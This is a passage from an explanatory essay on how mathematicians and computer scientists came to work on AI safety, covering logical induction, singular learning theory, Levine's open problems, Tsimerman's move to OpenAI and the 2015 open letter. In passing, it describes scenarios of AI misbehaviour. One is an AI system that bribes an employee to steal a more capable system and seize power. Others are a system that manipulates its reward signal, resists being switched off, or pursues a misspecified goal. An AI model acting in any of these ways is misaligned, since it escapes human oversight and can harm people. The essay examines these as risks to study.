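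In 2016, MIRI researchers approached uncertainty about mathematics in another way, with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to statements that a reasoner hasn't had time to prove or disprove. Levine explains it as a stock market. Each sentence of arithmetic is a stock, and each day the reasoner sets its price, which works as a probability, while a slow process keeps proving more theorems. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader who uses a reasonably fast (polynomial-time) strategy and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits from these prices. Its prices therefore can't have a pattern of errors that a fast strategy could exploit forever. This extends an old argument for ordinary probability, which says that someone with inconsistent beliefs will accept bets that are sure to lose money. A logical inductor facing an unfamiliar program could have some confidence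 that it will cooperate, even if nobody has found a proof.

### Did anyone take up the work?

Some people did work on this mathematics. A version of the FairBot paper appeared at a workshop of AAAI-14, a large AI conference, according to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). Critch proved a version of the result for programs with limited time, and later collected open problems in the area with Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell. Other researchers have studied programs that avoid the infinite regress by sometimes acting without simulating their opponent. An appendix of *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) works through the FairBot argument again. A group has also checked proofs of this kind of cooperation in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematical proofs.

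This literature is small, and MIRI doesn't deserve credit for all of it. For decades before FairBot, economists and computer scientists had been writing about programs that read each other's code, and some of them would presumably have continued without MIRI.

It is harder to find people who started working on alignment for the mathematics and stayed because of the danger. In 2026, a commenter on *Mathematicians are feeling the doom* asked whether turning alignment into "nice little math problem[s]" had ever recruited anyone this way, or had produced any obviously useful work. Another commenter recalled that in about 2012–2014 MIRI used to tell people that alignment was more of a mathematics problem than a programming problem. MIRI then mostly gave up on completing its technical agenda in time, the commenter said, and the state of the open problems was no longer clear. This is an informal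 recollection, but it fits MIRI's shift back towards policy and outreach. A mathematician who wanted to join in 2026 would have had trouble learning from MIRI's old work which problems were still worth solving.

### Geometry that already existed

Singular learning theory, by contrast, began outside AI safety. The statistician Sumio Watanabe used an existing branch of geometry to study statistical models, and people interested in safety later applied his theory to neural networks. They could experiment on the networks and compare the results with theorems.

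Training a neural network means adjusting the numbers inside it, called parameters, until its output fits a set of examples. A large network has an enormous number of settings that fit the examples perfectly but give different answers elsewhere. Older theories predicted how well a model would do on new data by counting its parameters, which doesn't work for large networks. Many parameter settings can compute the same function, so the best settings form curves or surfaces, with corners and crossings called singularities.

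Levine illustrates this with two simple error functions. If the error is w², with one parameter w, the settings whose error is below a small number ε form an interval of width 2√ε. If the error is a²b², with two parameters a and b, every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is perfect, so the good settings form a cross. The area of the cross shrinks roughly like √ε, apart from a logarithmic factor, which is much slower than the shrinkage in proportion to ε that one would normally expect with two parameters. The two-parameter model therefore has about as much room for good settings as a model with one parameter.

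Watanabe's theorem turns this into a formula. Suppose the model starts with a prior, a spread of probability over all its parameter settings. Average the probability that each setting gives to n observed examples, then take minus the logarithm. The result is the free energy, F, which is small if the model predicted the data well. For large n, and under some technical conditions:

F = nS + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability.

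The first term, nS, is the score that the true source of the data would get on the same examples. No model can do better than this on average. The second term is the penalty for not knowing the right parameters in advance. In an ordinary model with d parameters and a single best setting, the penalty is (d/2) log n, so each parameter adds ½ log n. In a singular model, the learning coefficient λ replaces d/2 and is often smaller. It measures how quickly the volume of good settings shrinks as the standard for a good setting rises, and it is ½ in both of Levine's examples. The number m describes the logarithmic factor, and it is 2 for the cross and 1 for the ordinary model.

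The same λ also gives the model's expected error on new examples, which is about λ/n. If several groups of settings fit the data equally well, the one with the smallest λ gets more and more of the probability as the data accumulate. In this precise sense, learning tends toward simple solutions, with simplicity measured by geometry rather than by the number of parameters.

Algebraic geometers already knew λ as the real log canonical threshold, and they had ways to calculate it for small models. For larger networks, researchers estimate it by random sampling near the solution that training found. The estimate has jumped at particular moments in training, apparently as new structure forms inside the network. The study of these jumps, called developmental interpretability, has so far mostly involved fairly small networks, and its validation is preliminary. Related methods have found tens of thousands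 of candidate structures in a billion-parameter language model.

The link to safety is that two networks can learn different things from the same examples. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to move right, and ignored the coin when the researchers moved it. A test with the coin in its usual place could not have revealed the problem, but a theory that predicted which solution training would find might.

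Singular learning theory can't yet do this. Watanabe's theorem is about an ideal form of learning that averages over all possible settings of a network's parameters, while engineers train a network by starting from one setting and adjusting it step by step. Nobody yet knows whether the same geometry governs both. Levine also points out that the theory doesn't imply that the preferred solution is the one people intended, and the simplest solution might well be to move right.

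This kind of work now has its own conferences and courses. ILIAD is a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment, and the Iliad Intensive is a month-long course for mathematicians, physicists and theoretical computer scientists. ODYSSEY, another alignment theory conference, collected open problems from several research groups in 2025. Kumar (2025), in *contributing to an open problems list*, invited contributions from people who work on formally verifying AI systems, and planned to include singular learning theory. He said that "submission" was too strong a word and that any thoughts would do.

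### Levine's invitation

Levine's *Math for AI Safety*, dated 13 September 2026, is the most systematic attempt so far to recruit mathematicians by offering them problems to work on. Levine had already done some related research. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) studies how to measure the conflict in a set of probability estimates, and uses the stated beliefs of language models as one application.

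Levine asks readers to consider becoming "civic" mathematicians, who choose problems partly by what the answers could do for people outside mathematics. He briefly mentions the risk of gradual disempowerment and refers readers to Xiaoyu He for a fuller account of the dangers. Most of the paper is mathematics. Each section explains why one area matters for safety, describes at least one theorem and ends with one or more open problems. The paper has eight open problems in total, and the public Math for AI Safety (MAIS) repository contains many more and accepts solutions, corrections and new problems.

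| Field | Question about AI | One of the open problems |
|---|---|---|
| Logic and game theory | When do agents that can read each other's code cooperate? | How long can proofs become in a bounded version of Löb's theorem? |
| Probability and causality | What does an agent believe about the world? | How many experiments does it take to work out a nearly optimal agent's model of cause and effect? |
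| Algebra | How does a network represent a concept? | When a network learns to multiply in a finite group, which of the group's representations does it use? |
| Analysis and geometry | Which solution does training find? | How often does a network learn "move right" when a few training examples put the coin elsewhere? |

The problem in logic continues the FairBot work. A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs, so Critch's version only searches proofs up to some length k. Two copies cooperate if k is large enough, but nobody knows how large that is in practice. If k has to be larger than any computer could handle, we can't learn much about real agents from the theorem.

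Levine's first problem, MAIS-01, concerns the step that makes the argument work. If □φ → φ has a proof k symbols long, Löb's theorem guarantees that φ also has a proof. The problem is to find the smallest function F such that φ always has a proof of at most F(k, |φ|) symbols, where |φ| is the length of φ. Levine would like an upper bound that is polynomial in k and |φ|, with explicit constants, for at least one standard system of axioms. He suggests starting with a much smaller task, which is to write two simple agents, give them a weak set of axioms and tabulate the smallest k at which they start to cooperate.

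MAIS-01 has already led to a correction. Levine asked the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol to check the problem, and it found a gap in the proof of Critch's bounded theorem, published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. It also proposed a repair. Critch corrected one of the theorem's assumptions in July 2026, and a computer has now checked a proof of a version of the theorem. This is evidence that the problem, whatever its relevance to AI safety, is precise enough for people and machines to find mistakes in each other's work.

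Levine also used AI models to prepare the invitation. He had Claude Opus 4 read and summarise about 100 papers on AI safety and draft each section, which he then edited extensively. One night in July 2026, Claude Fable 5 produced about 200 pages of open problems. Levine asked Sol to check whether they were really open, well posed and plausibly relevant to safety, and started the repository's list with those that passed. In 2013 it took a workshop to find one good problem. Now that Levine can get hundreds overnight, a shortage of problems is unlikely to be what keeps mathematicians away. They may reasonably wonder whether the problems are important, or whether an AI will solve them first.

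### Can anyone state the important part?

Several people in the discussion of *Mathematicians are feeling the doom* doubted that the problem-posing strategy could work. One thought many of the problems were "either ill-defined or too hard to be tractable", and a commenter who said they were a working mathematician agreed.

The complaint about difficulty is partly about programs, which are so varied that most general questions about what they do are hopeless. Mathematicians make progress only on classes of programs with a lot of structure. According to the first commenter, proofs about programs have been part of agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoning and deciding agents, since the beginning. FairBot is tractable because its designers chose a program that is easy to reason about, but there is no guarantee that the agents companies build will be as easy to reason about.

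Levine avoids this trap by posing small problems. His first case for one geometry problem has nine hidden neurons, and the coin problem is set on a line. A mathematician could plausibly solve either. But the systems people worry about are vastly larger, and we may learn little about them from a theorem about nine neurons. Levine expects readers who take up his problems to start with the simplest interesting case, as mathematicians normally do, which is sensible if there is enough time to reach the harder cases.

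The complaint that problems are ill-defined is harder to answer. The commenter's example was the "counterlogical", a statement about what would follow if some false mathematical claim were true. An agent that can prove it will choose one option may still need to think about what would happen if it chose the other. Readers of the 2013 paper had a similar difficulty with the choice between 5 and the gamble. The false claim isn't true in any consistent mathematical world, so someone has to decide what properties a counterlogical should have before anyone can prove theorems about it. The commenter thought this needed progress in philosophy, but did not think it was impossible.

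Another participant went further and said that alignment is more of a philosophical and conceptual problem than a mathematical one. They did not think anyone could usefully direct newcomers to the parts that matter, because people rarely stay with a large unresolved question for years without replacing it with an easier one. In their opinion, three times as much alignment research as was done in the past two decades would still not come close to a solution. They admitted that they might be deluded. This view is difficult to test, because if nobody can state the central problem, nobody can easily tell whether work has made progress on it. But it explains how MIRI's researchers could produce good theorems and still feel far from their goal.

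One commenter thought that controlling AI would require a deeply mathematical theory of mind. Another replied that so far people had mostly used mathematics to make AI more capable, with little regard for whether anyone could control it. The second commenter thought mathematics was good training for alignment research, but would not recommend spending most of one's training time on it.

Levine claims only that preventing harm from AI is partly a mathematical problem, which is modest enough to withstand much of this criticism. He leaves the questions of what AI should do and who should decide to philosophy, ethics, economics and politics. He concentrates on making systems legible, steerable and cooperative because he thinks mathematicians can define and measure these properties. He reports that many safety researchers feel something essential is missing from this list. In one of his problems,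 about how networks learn in stages, the reader has to find the right definition before proving anything. The repository opened only in 2026, so there has been little time to see whether mathematicians will work on its problems.

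## What happens when mathematicians are asked to take the danger seriously?

Mathematicians can start working on AI safety through Levine's open problems without believing in the danger. Other advocates have argued directly that the danger is real, or have looked for talented young people who haven't yet chosen a career.

### Starting with students

SPARC, the summer programme that MIRI supported, takes mathematically gifted teenagers. Andrew Critch, who proved the bounded version of the FairBot result, co-founded it. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, approved a grant to give olympiad medallists copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's novel in which Harry is a child scientist who investigates magic by experiment. The novel has very little to do with AI, but readers who like it can easily go on to Yudkowsky's writing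 about AI. MIRI also ran workshops for programmers, called AI Risk for Computer Scientists, where participants discussed the danger and MIRI looked for people to hire.

It is hard to tell how well any of this worked. Some teenagers who apply to a summer camp about reasoning would have found Yudkowsky's work anyway, so even a long list of alumni in AI safety jobs would prove little without a comparison to similar students who didn't attend. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

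The novel was an easy target for critics because anyone can read it free online. Recruiting teenagers raises a more serious concern because they have little experience of judging speculative arguments from adults they admire. Workshops that double as job interviews give participants a reason to sound more convinced than they are.

### Jacob Tsimerman

Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, is the most prominent mathematician to move into AI safety. He seems to have come to it through his friend Critch, whom he has known since they went to the same mathematics camp. In September 2025 the two published a paper for people who hear that AI could cause extinction and ask "But how?"

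In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) define omnicide as an event that kills all or almost all humans. They sort such events into five categories by who, if anyone, intended the killing, and tell a story for each.

| Who intends to kill? | The story |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy and elections. Solar panels become more profitable than farms, and people starve. |
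| States | Rival countries program drone fleets to retaliate automatically when an enemy crosses a line. One reprisal sets off another until there is a world war. |
| Institutions | A robotics company fighting its government releases a deadly pathogen, and fails to buy its safety with a vaccine that only it has. |
| Individuals | People who want everyone dead rehearse an attack in simulated worlds until they have fixed every flaw in the plan. |
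| AI itself | A social media system bribes an employee to steal a more capable system. The two take power, and later use the surviving humans as raw material. |

An event that fits several categories belongs to whichever comes first in the order above. If someone intends to kill some people and nearly everyone dies as a result, the omnicide is intentional, which is why the drone war counts.

The five categories cover every case by definition, so the classification can't show that any of these events is likely. Any argument that they are likely has to come from the stories, each of which requires many things to go wrong in turn. Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities. They also leave out solutions, because any means of preventing omnicide gives somebody power, and who should have that power is a political question.

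They thought that people might privately find such scenarios sensible and still feel odd raising them. Their main aim was to show people that others take the danger seriously too, which they believed was necessary to prevent a catastrophe. A well-known mathematician's name on the paper probably helps with this more than any of the stories do.

On 23 July 2026 Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's profile of him that day, *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), reported that he expected AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. He had stopped taking graduate students because he worried about preparing them for a career that might not exist. He had also moved his research towards AI safety, where he thinks mathematicians can help to explain how groups of AI agents behave and can prove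 that complex systems won't act in unintended ways. He thinks the risks are great enough to call for the certainty of a proof.

A few hours after the medal ceremony at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia, Tsimerman announced that he was going to work on safety at OpenAI. Freiberger and Thomas (2026), in their report on the congress, *ICM 2026*, name his new employer as Google DeepMind, but this is almost certainly a mistake. Coda Story and BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* both say OpenAI, and within weeks he was helping to organise a meeting at OpenAI's offices. It is less clear whether he has left his university for good. BetaKit reports that he is leaving it, while Freiberger and Thomas say that the move is temporary and that he remains a professor there.

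According to BetaKit, he joined a company because he considers AI safety the most important question of our time and thinks a machine learning lab is the best place to work on it. In an interview also published in 2026, he said there was "a good chance AI will lead to human extinction". He would support a complete pause in AI development but doubted it would happen, so he thought it important to stay close to the technology.

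Advocates can't claim much credit for this. When that interview came out, a member of an online forum about AI risk suggested that somebody contact him. A member who planned to do so wasn't sure what to ask for, and wondered about asking him to sign a statement. He had published the taxonomy by then. His friendship with Critch may well have mattered, but nobody has described how he changed his mind, or said whether he needed to.

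He is also a poor guide to what other mathematicians will do. He told Quanta Magazine that he loves being the first to solve hard problems, and at 16 he gave up olympiads after a perfect score because he had nothing left to win. A Fields Medal puts a research mathematician in a similar position. Someone who knows him slightly said in an online discussion that he has a black belt in judo, performs improvised comedy and likes to try new things. Perhaps he would have looked for something else to do even if AI were harmless.

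Some colleagues criticized the decision. One mathematics professor, speaking anonymously to Coda Story, called it "a dick move". The machine learning professor Luca Ambrogioni said it was "like hiring Lionel Messi as project manager".

### Arguing with colleagues

People won't worry about machines that outthink them unless they believe such machines are possible. Tsimerman argued about this with Peter Sarnak, his doctoral supervisor. Sarnak thought we could learn more about olympiads than about AI from AI's success on olympiad problems. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Tsimerman asked him what an AI would have to do before he took it seriously.

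Sarnak later proposed a test in which a system must decide, without outside data or theory, whether a deep conjecture is true, given only the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan's original statement of it. He expects the system to fail, because modern proofs depend on theories that people built up over generations. This test is much harder than the ones AI companies set themselves. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down, which would settle one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Some ten thousand software agents had produced it in 88 hours. They had presumably learned from human mathematics, so the proof would not pass Sarnak's test, but it would be a far greater achievement than success in a school competition.

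A mathematician could accept all this and still see no threat to humanity, because the argument for existential risk also depends on the claims that such systems may pursue the wrong goals and that people may fail to stop them. Xiaoyu He wrote *Existential Risk from AI: An Exposition for Mathematicians* to make this fuller case. Levine recommends it, and so does Tasmin Chu, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, whose advice to mathematicians is quite different. Chu recommends it at the end of an essay that urges them not to collaborate with AI companies at all.

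A later set of questions and answers is for mathematicians who accept the danger but doubt they can contribute. One question is why so many people should work on one problem. The writer replies that AI safety is a large collection of problems, which include making a system adopt the goals its designers chose, deciding which goals to choose, and checking that nobody is secretly training a dangerous model during a pause. The writer compares this with the Second World War, when mathematicians worked on codes, ballistics and the atomic bomb.

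Mathematicians may also think that AI research is ugly. The writer offers agent foundations as a counterexample, and adds that AI models can now do the tedious calculations, which leaves people to choose good questions. Anyone interested can start a reading group, contact a student AI safety group or apply for a fellowship lasting a few months. The writer expects that mathematicians may soon find it easier to get philanthropic funding for AI safety than US National Science Foundation funding for mathematics.

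LessWrong automatically rejected this document, because its writer had used two AI models to help write it and the forum doesn't allow that.

The only figure for how well direct argument works comes from a LessWrong poster who reported raising the p(doom) of about 20 acquaintances above 5%. The poster mostly stated their own views when the subject came up and recommended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, but later found that people were more likely to read a review of it. The poster sometimes had to be forceful to keep people from switching to more comfortable topics.

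This evidence is weak. The poster doesn't say how many people they failed to convince, what the 20 believed beforehand or whether they still believed it a month later. People may also give a higher number to a forceful friend than they would on an anonymous form. AI was also improving very quickly at the time, and the poster's colleagues had met the same argument with incredulous stares a year earlier, which suggests that much of the change in opinion was due to events. Another member of the forum proposed sending people different introductions at random and comparing the results. That would better show which ones work, but it would still provide little evidence of whether anyone acts on them.

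The poster describes mathematicians' mood as doom "mostly in the 'lose our jobs' sense". That mood makes it easy to start a conversation with them about AI, but hard to interpret what comes of it. In early August 2026, about 40 people met at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco to discuss what mathematicians will do once AI surpasses them at research. The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* (2026) reports that Tsimerman helped organise the meeting and that Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto gave a talk called "The End of Mathematics". Litt meant the end of human expertise in the subject, which he considered unlikely. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who also helped organise the meeting, raised a move into AI safety as one of several possible futures for the profession. The article discloses that the Post has a content partnership with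 OpenAI.

### FrontierMath

Some mathematicians already had a reason to be wary of OpenAI. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, had asked mathematicians to write very hard problems with answers that a computer could check for FrontierMath, a test of AI models' mathematical ability. OpenAI paid for the test and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but many contributors did not know this. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a record score on the test for its model o3.

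Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement earlier and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. It also said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems. Some contributors later said they were not sure they would have taken part if they had known about the arrangement.

Someone worried about existential risk could object even to a fully disclosed arrangement, because a company can use a good test to improve its models at whatever the test measures. The question-and-answer document for mathematicians says FrontierMath and similar tests probably helped make current models so strong at mathematics. Its writer wants mathematicians to use the same skill to design safety tests.

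The dispute damaged trust among the people it affected, but nobody has measured its effect on mathematicians in general. Cooperation continued. In 2026 Timothy Gowers helped check one of OpenAI's proofs, and Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard helped write a version of another that people could follow. But the disclosure problem and the worry about strengthening the models have become part of a wider argument about whether mathematicians should deal with AI companies at all.

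### Whether to work with the companies

Tsimerman's answer is to join an AI company and work on safety there. An employee can study the most capable models directly and may influence how the company builds them. But a Fields medallist brings prestige, which the company can use whether or not it follows his advice. In *Mathematicians need to act*, Chu (2026) doubts that the safety teams at OpenAI and Anthropic do more good than harm. She expects AI to drive talented people out of mathematics and the companies then to hire them into safety departments "to solve the problems that they are actively creating".

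The LessWrong poster would rather mathematicians stayed away from the labs, or at least heard the case for existential risk before they went. Other members of the forum discussed why this is a difficult message. A mathematician who fails to prove a theorem rarely makes it harder for others to prove, so mathematicians are not used to the idea that effort can make a problem worse. People also find it hard to admit that a problem is real if all they can do about it is refrain from something. Two equally worried people can also disagree about whether to take the same lab job because, as one member said, the work looks more reasonable to someone who thinks the main danger is that bad people will misuse AI.

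Chu also wants mathematicians to refuse, but her main concern is human understanding of mathematics, and she mentions "catastrophic risks" only in passing. She wrote her essay after OpenAI released ten new results on 1 August 2026, one of which answered a famous question in group theory. She was struck that they had cost only about $2,000 at the company's usual prices. She argues that doctoral students learn by proving modest results, and that if AI can prove those results, students may never become capable of anything harder. She expects others to leave because they no longer feel useful.

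She therefore tells colleagues not to take jobs or internships at AI companies, check proofs for them or accept free subscriptions. She thinks mathematicians have some power over the companies, which need them to verify results and make the products look impressive. She makes an exception for work on AI safety, which she calls critically important, provided people do it from an adversarial position. The LessWrong poster would probably give a young mathematician similar advice about safety work.

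Max Weinreich of the City University of New York goes further, arguing that mathematicians should not use AI and should use their "intellectual authority to oppose its development", according to Coda Story. He worries about the environmental and financial consequences of the AI boom as well as about mathematics.

It is unclear how many mathematicians would join such a refusal. More than 2,600 people signed a petition to boycott the Philadelphia congress over the war in Iran, growing authoritarianism in the United States and the risks to visiting academics. Ila Varma, who helped to launch the petition, takes this as a sign that mathematicians could resist AI companies too, but someone could sign it for those reasons and still use ChatGPT every day. Chu herself expects OpenAI to keep proving theorems whatever mathematicians decide, and calls for political campaigns to regulate the industry.

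Terence Tao advises mathematicians to adapt. In a public lecture at the congress, the day after Tsimerman's announcement, he adopted the working hypothesis that AI tools will keep improving. Machines would then do much of the problem-solving, he said, and people would spend more of their time checking proofs, explaining them and deciding what theory the next generation should learn. He compared this to the early twentieth century, when paradoxes shook the foundations of mathematics and the subject came out stronger, according to Freiberger and Thomas. Tsimerman was gloomier in his lecture a few days after the announcement. He expected AI to also outdo people at proposing conjectures and definitions, and told the audience that it was "ok to grieve".

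Tao's advice is about how mathematics can survive powerful AI and does not imply that powerful AI is safe. Less than two months after giving it, he supported the Royal Society fellows' letter about the pace of AI development. Tao has unusual influence over what other mathematicians think. One researcher told Coda Story that "the social pressure to agree with Terry Tao is really strong". According to the document that Tao's AI assistant maintains about his views, he wants his influence on this discussion to diminish as others speak up.

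### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians had made their largest collective statement about AI a month before the congress. The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics grew out of a workshop at the Lorentz Center in Leiden in September 2025. A small working group wrote the text over eight months and published it in June 2026. The International Mathematical Union, which runs the congress, endorsed it. Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics* reported more than 130 signatories at publication. The declaration's official list, *Signatories*, later grew to 4,443 names.

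That is a lot of mathematicians, and advocates might be tempted to count them as allies. But the Declaration is about something else. The Next Web's *The world’s mathematicians just issued a formal declaration* sets out its five complaints:

- AI produces arguments that look right and may be wrong.
- Models draw on mathematicians' work without citing it.
- Universities and funders are starting to reward the use of AI for its own sake.
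- Companies announce results in press releases before experts have reviewed them.
- Researchers may choose questions because a machine can answer them, even if they aren't the important ones.

In response to these complaints, the Leiden Declaration recommends that mathematicians say when they have used AI, take responsibility for the correctness of their papers and refuse to list an AI system as an author. It also recommends that their organisations negotiate licences that stop companies from training models on published work without consent. One signatory, Hans-Christoph Grunau, commented on the declaration's list that it mattered most to him that human authors take full responsibility for having checked their proofs.

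The drafters do discuss harm outside mathematics. They point out that computers can check formal proofs automatically, which gives companies an almost unlimited supply of feedback for training models, and that companies sell some of the resulting models for "warfare, oppression, mass surveillance, and the undermining of democracy". Some of these serious dangers also appear in broader lists of catastrophic risks from AI, but they come from people using AI. Someone could fear all of them and still think it absurd that AI could escape human control.

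Part of the Declaration conflicts with the case for existential risk. The drafters tell policymakers "Don't believe the hype", because technology companies profit from overstating what their products can do. They also doubt that skill at proving theorems will turn into general reasoning ability. Advocates of AI safety usually argue that capabilities are growing quickly and that governments underestimate them. The number of signatures doesn't show how many mathematicians fear extinction, because someone who expects catastrophe could sign for the demands about transparency and consent, while someone who thinks AI is mostly marketing could sign for the warning about hype.

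## How did safety become a respectable subject in computer science?

Computer scientists had signed a similarly broad text eleven years before the Leiden Declaration. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed it, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and researchers who thought his fears were misplaced. Only six years earlier, a panel of leading AI researchers had wanted to tell the public that machines were unlikely to escape human control.

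### The panel of 2008–09

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, set up the panel while he was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 panel members, including Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni, Sebastian Thrun and Barbara Grosz. The panel did not include Stuart Russell or anyone from Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute.

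The panel met at Asilomar in February 2009, partly because the biologists had met there in 1975. But in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) warned against taking the comparison too far. The biologists had faced an urgent problem, whereas AI scientists openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

One group of panellists considered whether people might lose control of AI. The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. The group suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turning attention to shorter-term problems.

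The chairs' interim report contains very little argument for this conclusion. The chairs observed that the idea was popular with futurists, novelists and film-makers, which is no reason to think it false. The slow pace of research was a better reason, but it showed only that the danger wasn't close. In *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for a 2015 talk, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped".

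The panel still wanted more research on how to understand and verify what complex systems might do. Some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". Another group recommended work on systems that explain their reasoning, on smooth transitions between automated and human control, and on defences against malicious software that learns. The panellists therefore supported much of what people later called AI safety, but rejected the reason advocates gave for it.

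Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traces a long-running Stanford project back to this panel. The project's topics included loss of control.

### Bostrom's book and Russell's textbook

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) collected the arguments for existential risk in a single academic book. One of its themes is how hard it is to repair a badly chosen goal. For example, a superintelligence told to make one million paperclips and then shut down could never be completely sure that it had counted correctly, so it would have a reason to keep counting and eventually to turn the planet into counting equipment. Burden et al. report that Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book and that it brought the subject to a wider audience.

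This publicity did not necessarily impress computer scientists. Bostrom was a philosopher, and Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) objected that Musk, Gates and the physicist Stephen Hawking had not worked substantially on AI.

It was harder to say this about Russell. He and Peter Norvig of Google had written the standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. More than 1,300 colleges and universities use it, according to Ford's *Stuart J. Russell*. In 2014 Russell joined the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge as its AI expert.

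He presented the danger as a consequence of how his own field defined success. AI researchers usually give a machine an objective and try to make the machine better at achieving it. If they get the objective slightly wrong, a better machine may do more harm. Russell and Norvig's textbook already had a harmless example, a robot vacuum cleaner that must collect as much dirt as possible. If it can, it will dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, over and over. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. Any student who had used the textbook could understand the problem without reading about superintelligence.

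### Puerto Rico

In the first days of January 2015, the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers and advocates together in San Juan. Its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a scientific organising committee that included Horvitz, Selman, Russell, Norvig and the three founders of DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought. The organisers kept journalists out and promised that nobody would share a participant's remarks without permission.

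The programme began with law, economics and jobs. On the second morning speakers discussed how and when people might create human-level AI. The session "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" did not come until that afternoon. Bostrom, Selman and Musk gave talks, as did Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who helped pay for the conference. The panellists included Yudkowsky, Shane Legg of DeepMind and Vernor Vinge, whom Martin Rees had placed at or beyond the edge of the visionary fringe.

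Selman's slides are the best evidence of why opinion had shifted since 2009, because he had co-chaired the sceptical panel. He thought a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because of technical progress. After more than fifty years, machines were starting to see and hear, so researchers could now use the many planning and reasoning techniques they had developed on the assumption that machines would eventually be able to perceive. He also mentioned the unexpected success of deep learning and the large sums companies were spending.

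Selman didn't mention Bostrom's book as a cause, but he was explaining why his colleagues thought powerful AI was nearer, and someone could believe that without worrying about losing control of it. The conference gave them a reason to worry and people to discuss it with.

He also pointed out that researchers had not agreed on what to do. The biologists of 1975 could contain or ban particular experiments, but a technology as general as face recognition would be much harder to restrict. He thought safeguards built into AI systems were more promising, and noted that they offered "many interesting research opportunities".

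### A letter that almost anyone could sign

The organisers took the same approach in the open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which is only a few paragraphs long. The signatories say that AI is progressing steadily, that its benefits could be huge and that researchers should learn to avoid "potential pitfalls". They recommend more research because "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

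The letter cites the panel of 2008–09 as a precedent. It does not use the words "extinction", "catastrophe" or "superintelligence", give a probability or date that signatories would have to accept, or suggest that anyone stop building AI. People could therefore sign it whether they feared the end of humanity or wanted self-driving cars to brake properly.

Both kinds of people signed. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Nate Soares did, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three leaders of deep learning. At least eight of the 25 members of the earlier panel also signed, including Etzioni. According to a commenter on *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a LessWrong discussion, LeCun thought at about this time that human-level AI was not near, and that people should talk about its dangers but not act on them yet.

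*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the version of the letter printed in AAAI's magazine, already had nearly 7,000 signatures. Eminent people had agreed that making AI safe was a proper subject for research, but they had not said how dangerous they thought AI was. A LessWrong member who posted the conference slides, in *Slides online from The Future of AI*, was therefore only half right in saying, with delight, that "AI risk concerns" were "going mainstream".

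Most of the persuasion was in a longer document with the same title, which the letter cited for examples. In it, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) divided technical research into four problems and discussed each one first for systems that already existed or soon would, and then for much more capable ones.

| Problem | Near-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: does the system meet its formal requirements? | Proving that a self-driving car obeys its specification | Proving something about a system that repeatedly rewrites itself |
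| Validity: were they the right requirements? | The vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt | A system that manipulates the signal meant to reward it |
| Security: can someone interfere with it? | Defending a system against hackers | Containing a system that might itself be the attacker |
| Control: can people correct it once it is running? | Handing a car back to its driver | Switching off a system that has reason to resist |

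A proof alone isn't enough, because verification is different from validity. An engineer might prove that a system's behaviour will satisfy certain requirements if its environment satisfies certain assumptions. But the assumptions may be false in the real world. The requirements may also be wrong, as they are for the vacuum cleaner, and then the proof only guarantees that the machine does the wrong thing. Nobody can prove that the requirements capture what people want, because that has no formal definition to check them against.

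Computer scientists who worked on the near-term examples were already working on problems close to the long-term ones. Under the long-term heading, Russell and colleagues included the self-reference problem that MIRI had been studying, and cited MIRI's paper on programs that cooperate. They also quoted the 2009 panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion and its request for more research.

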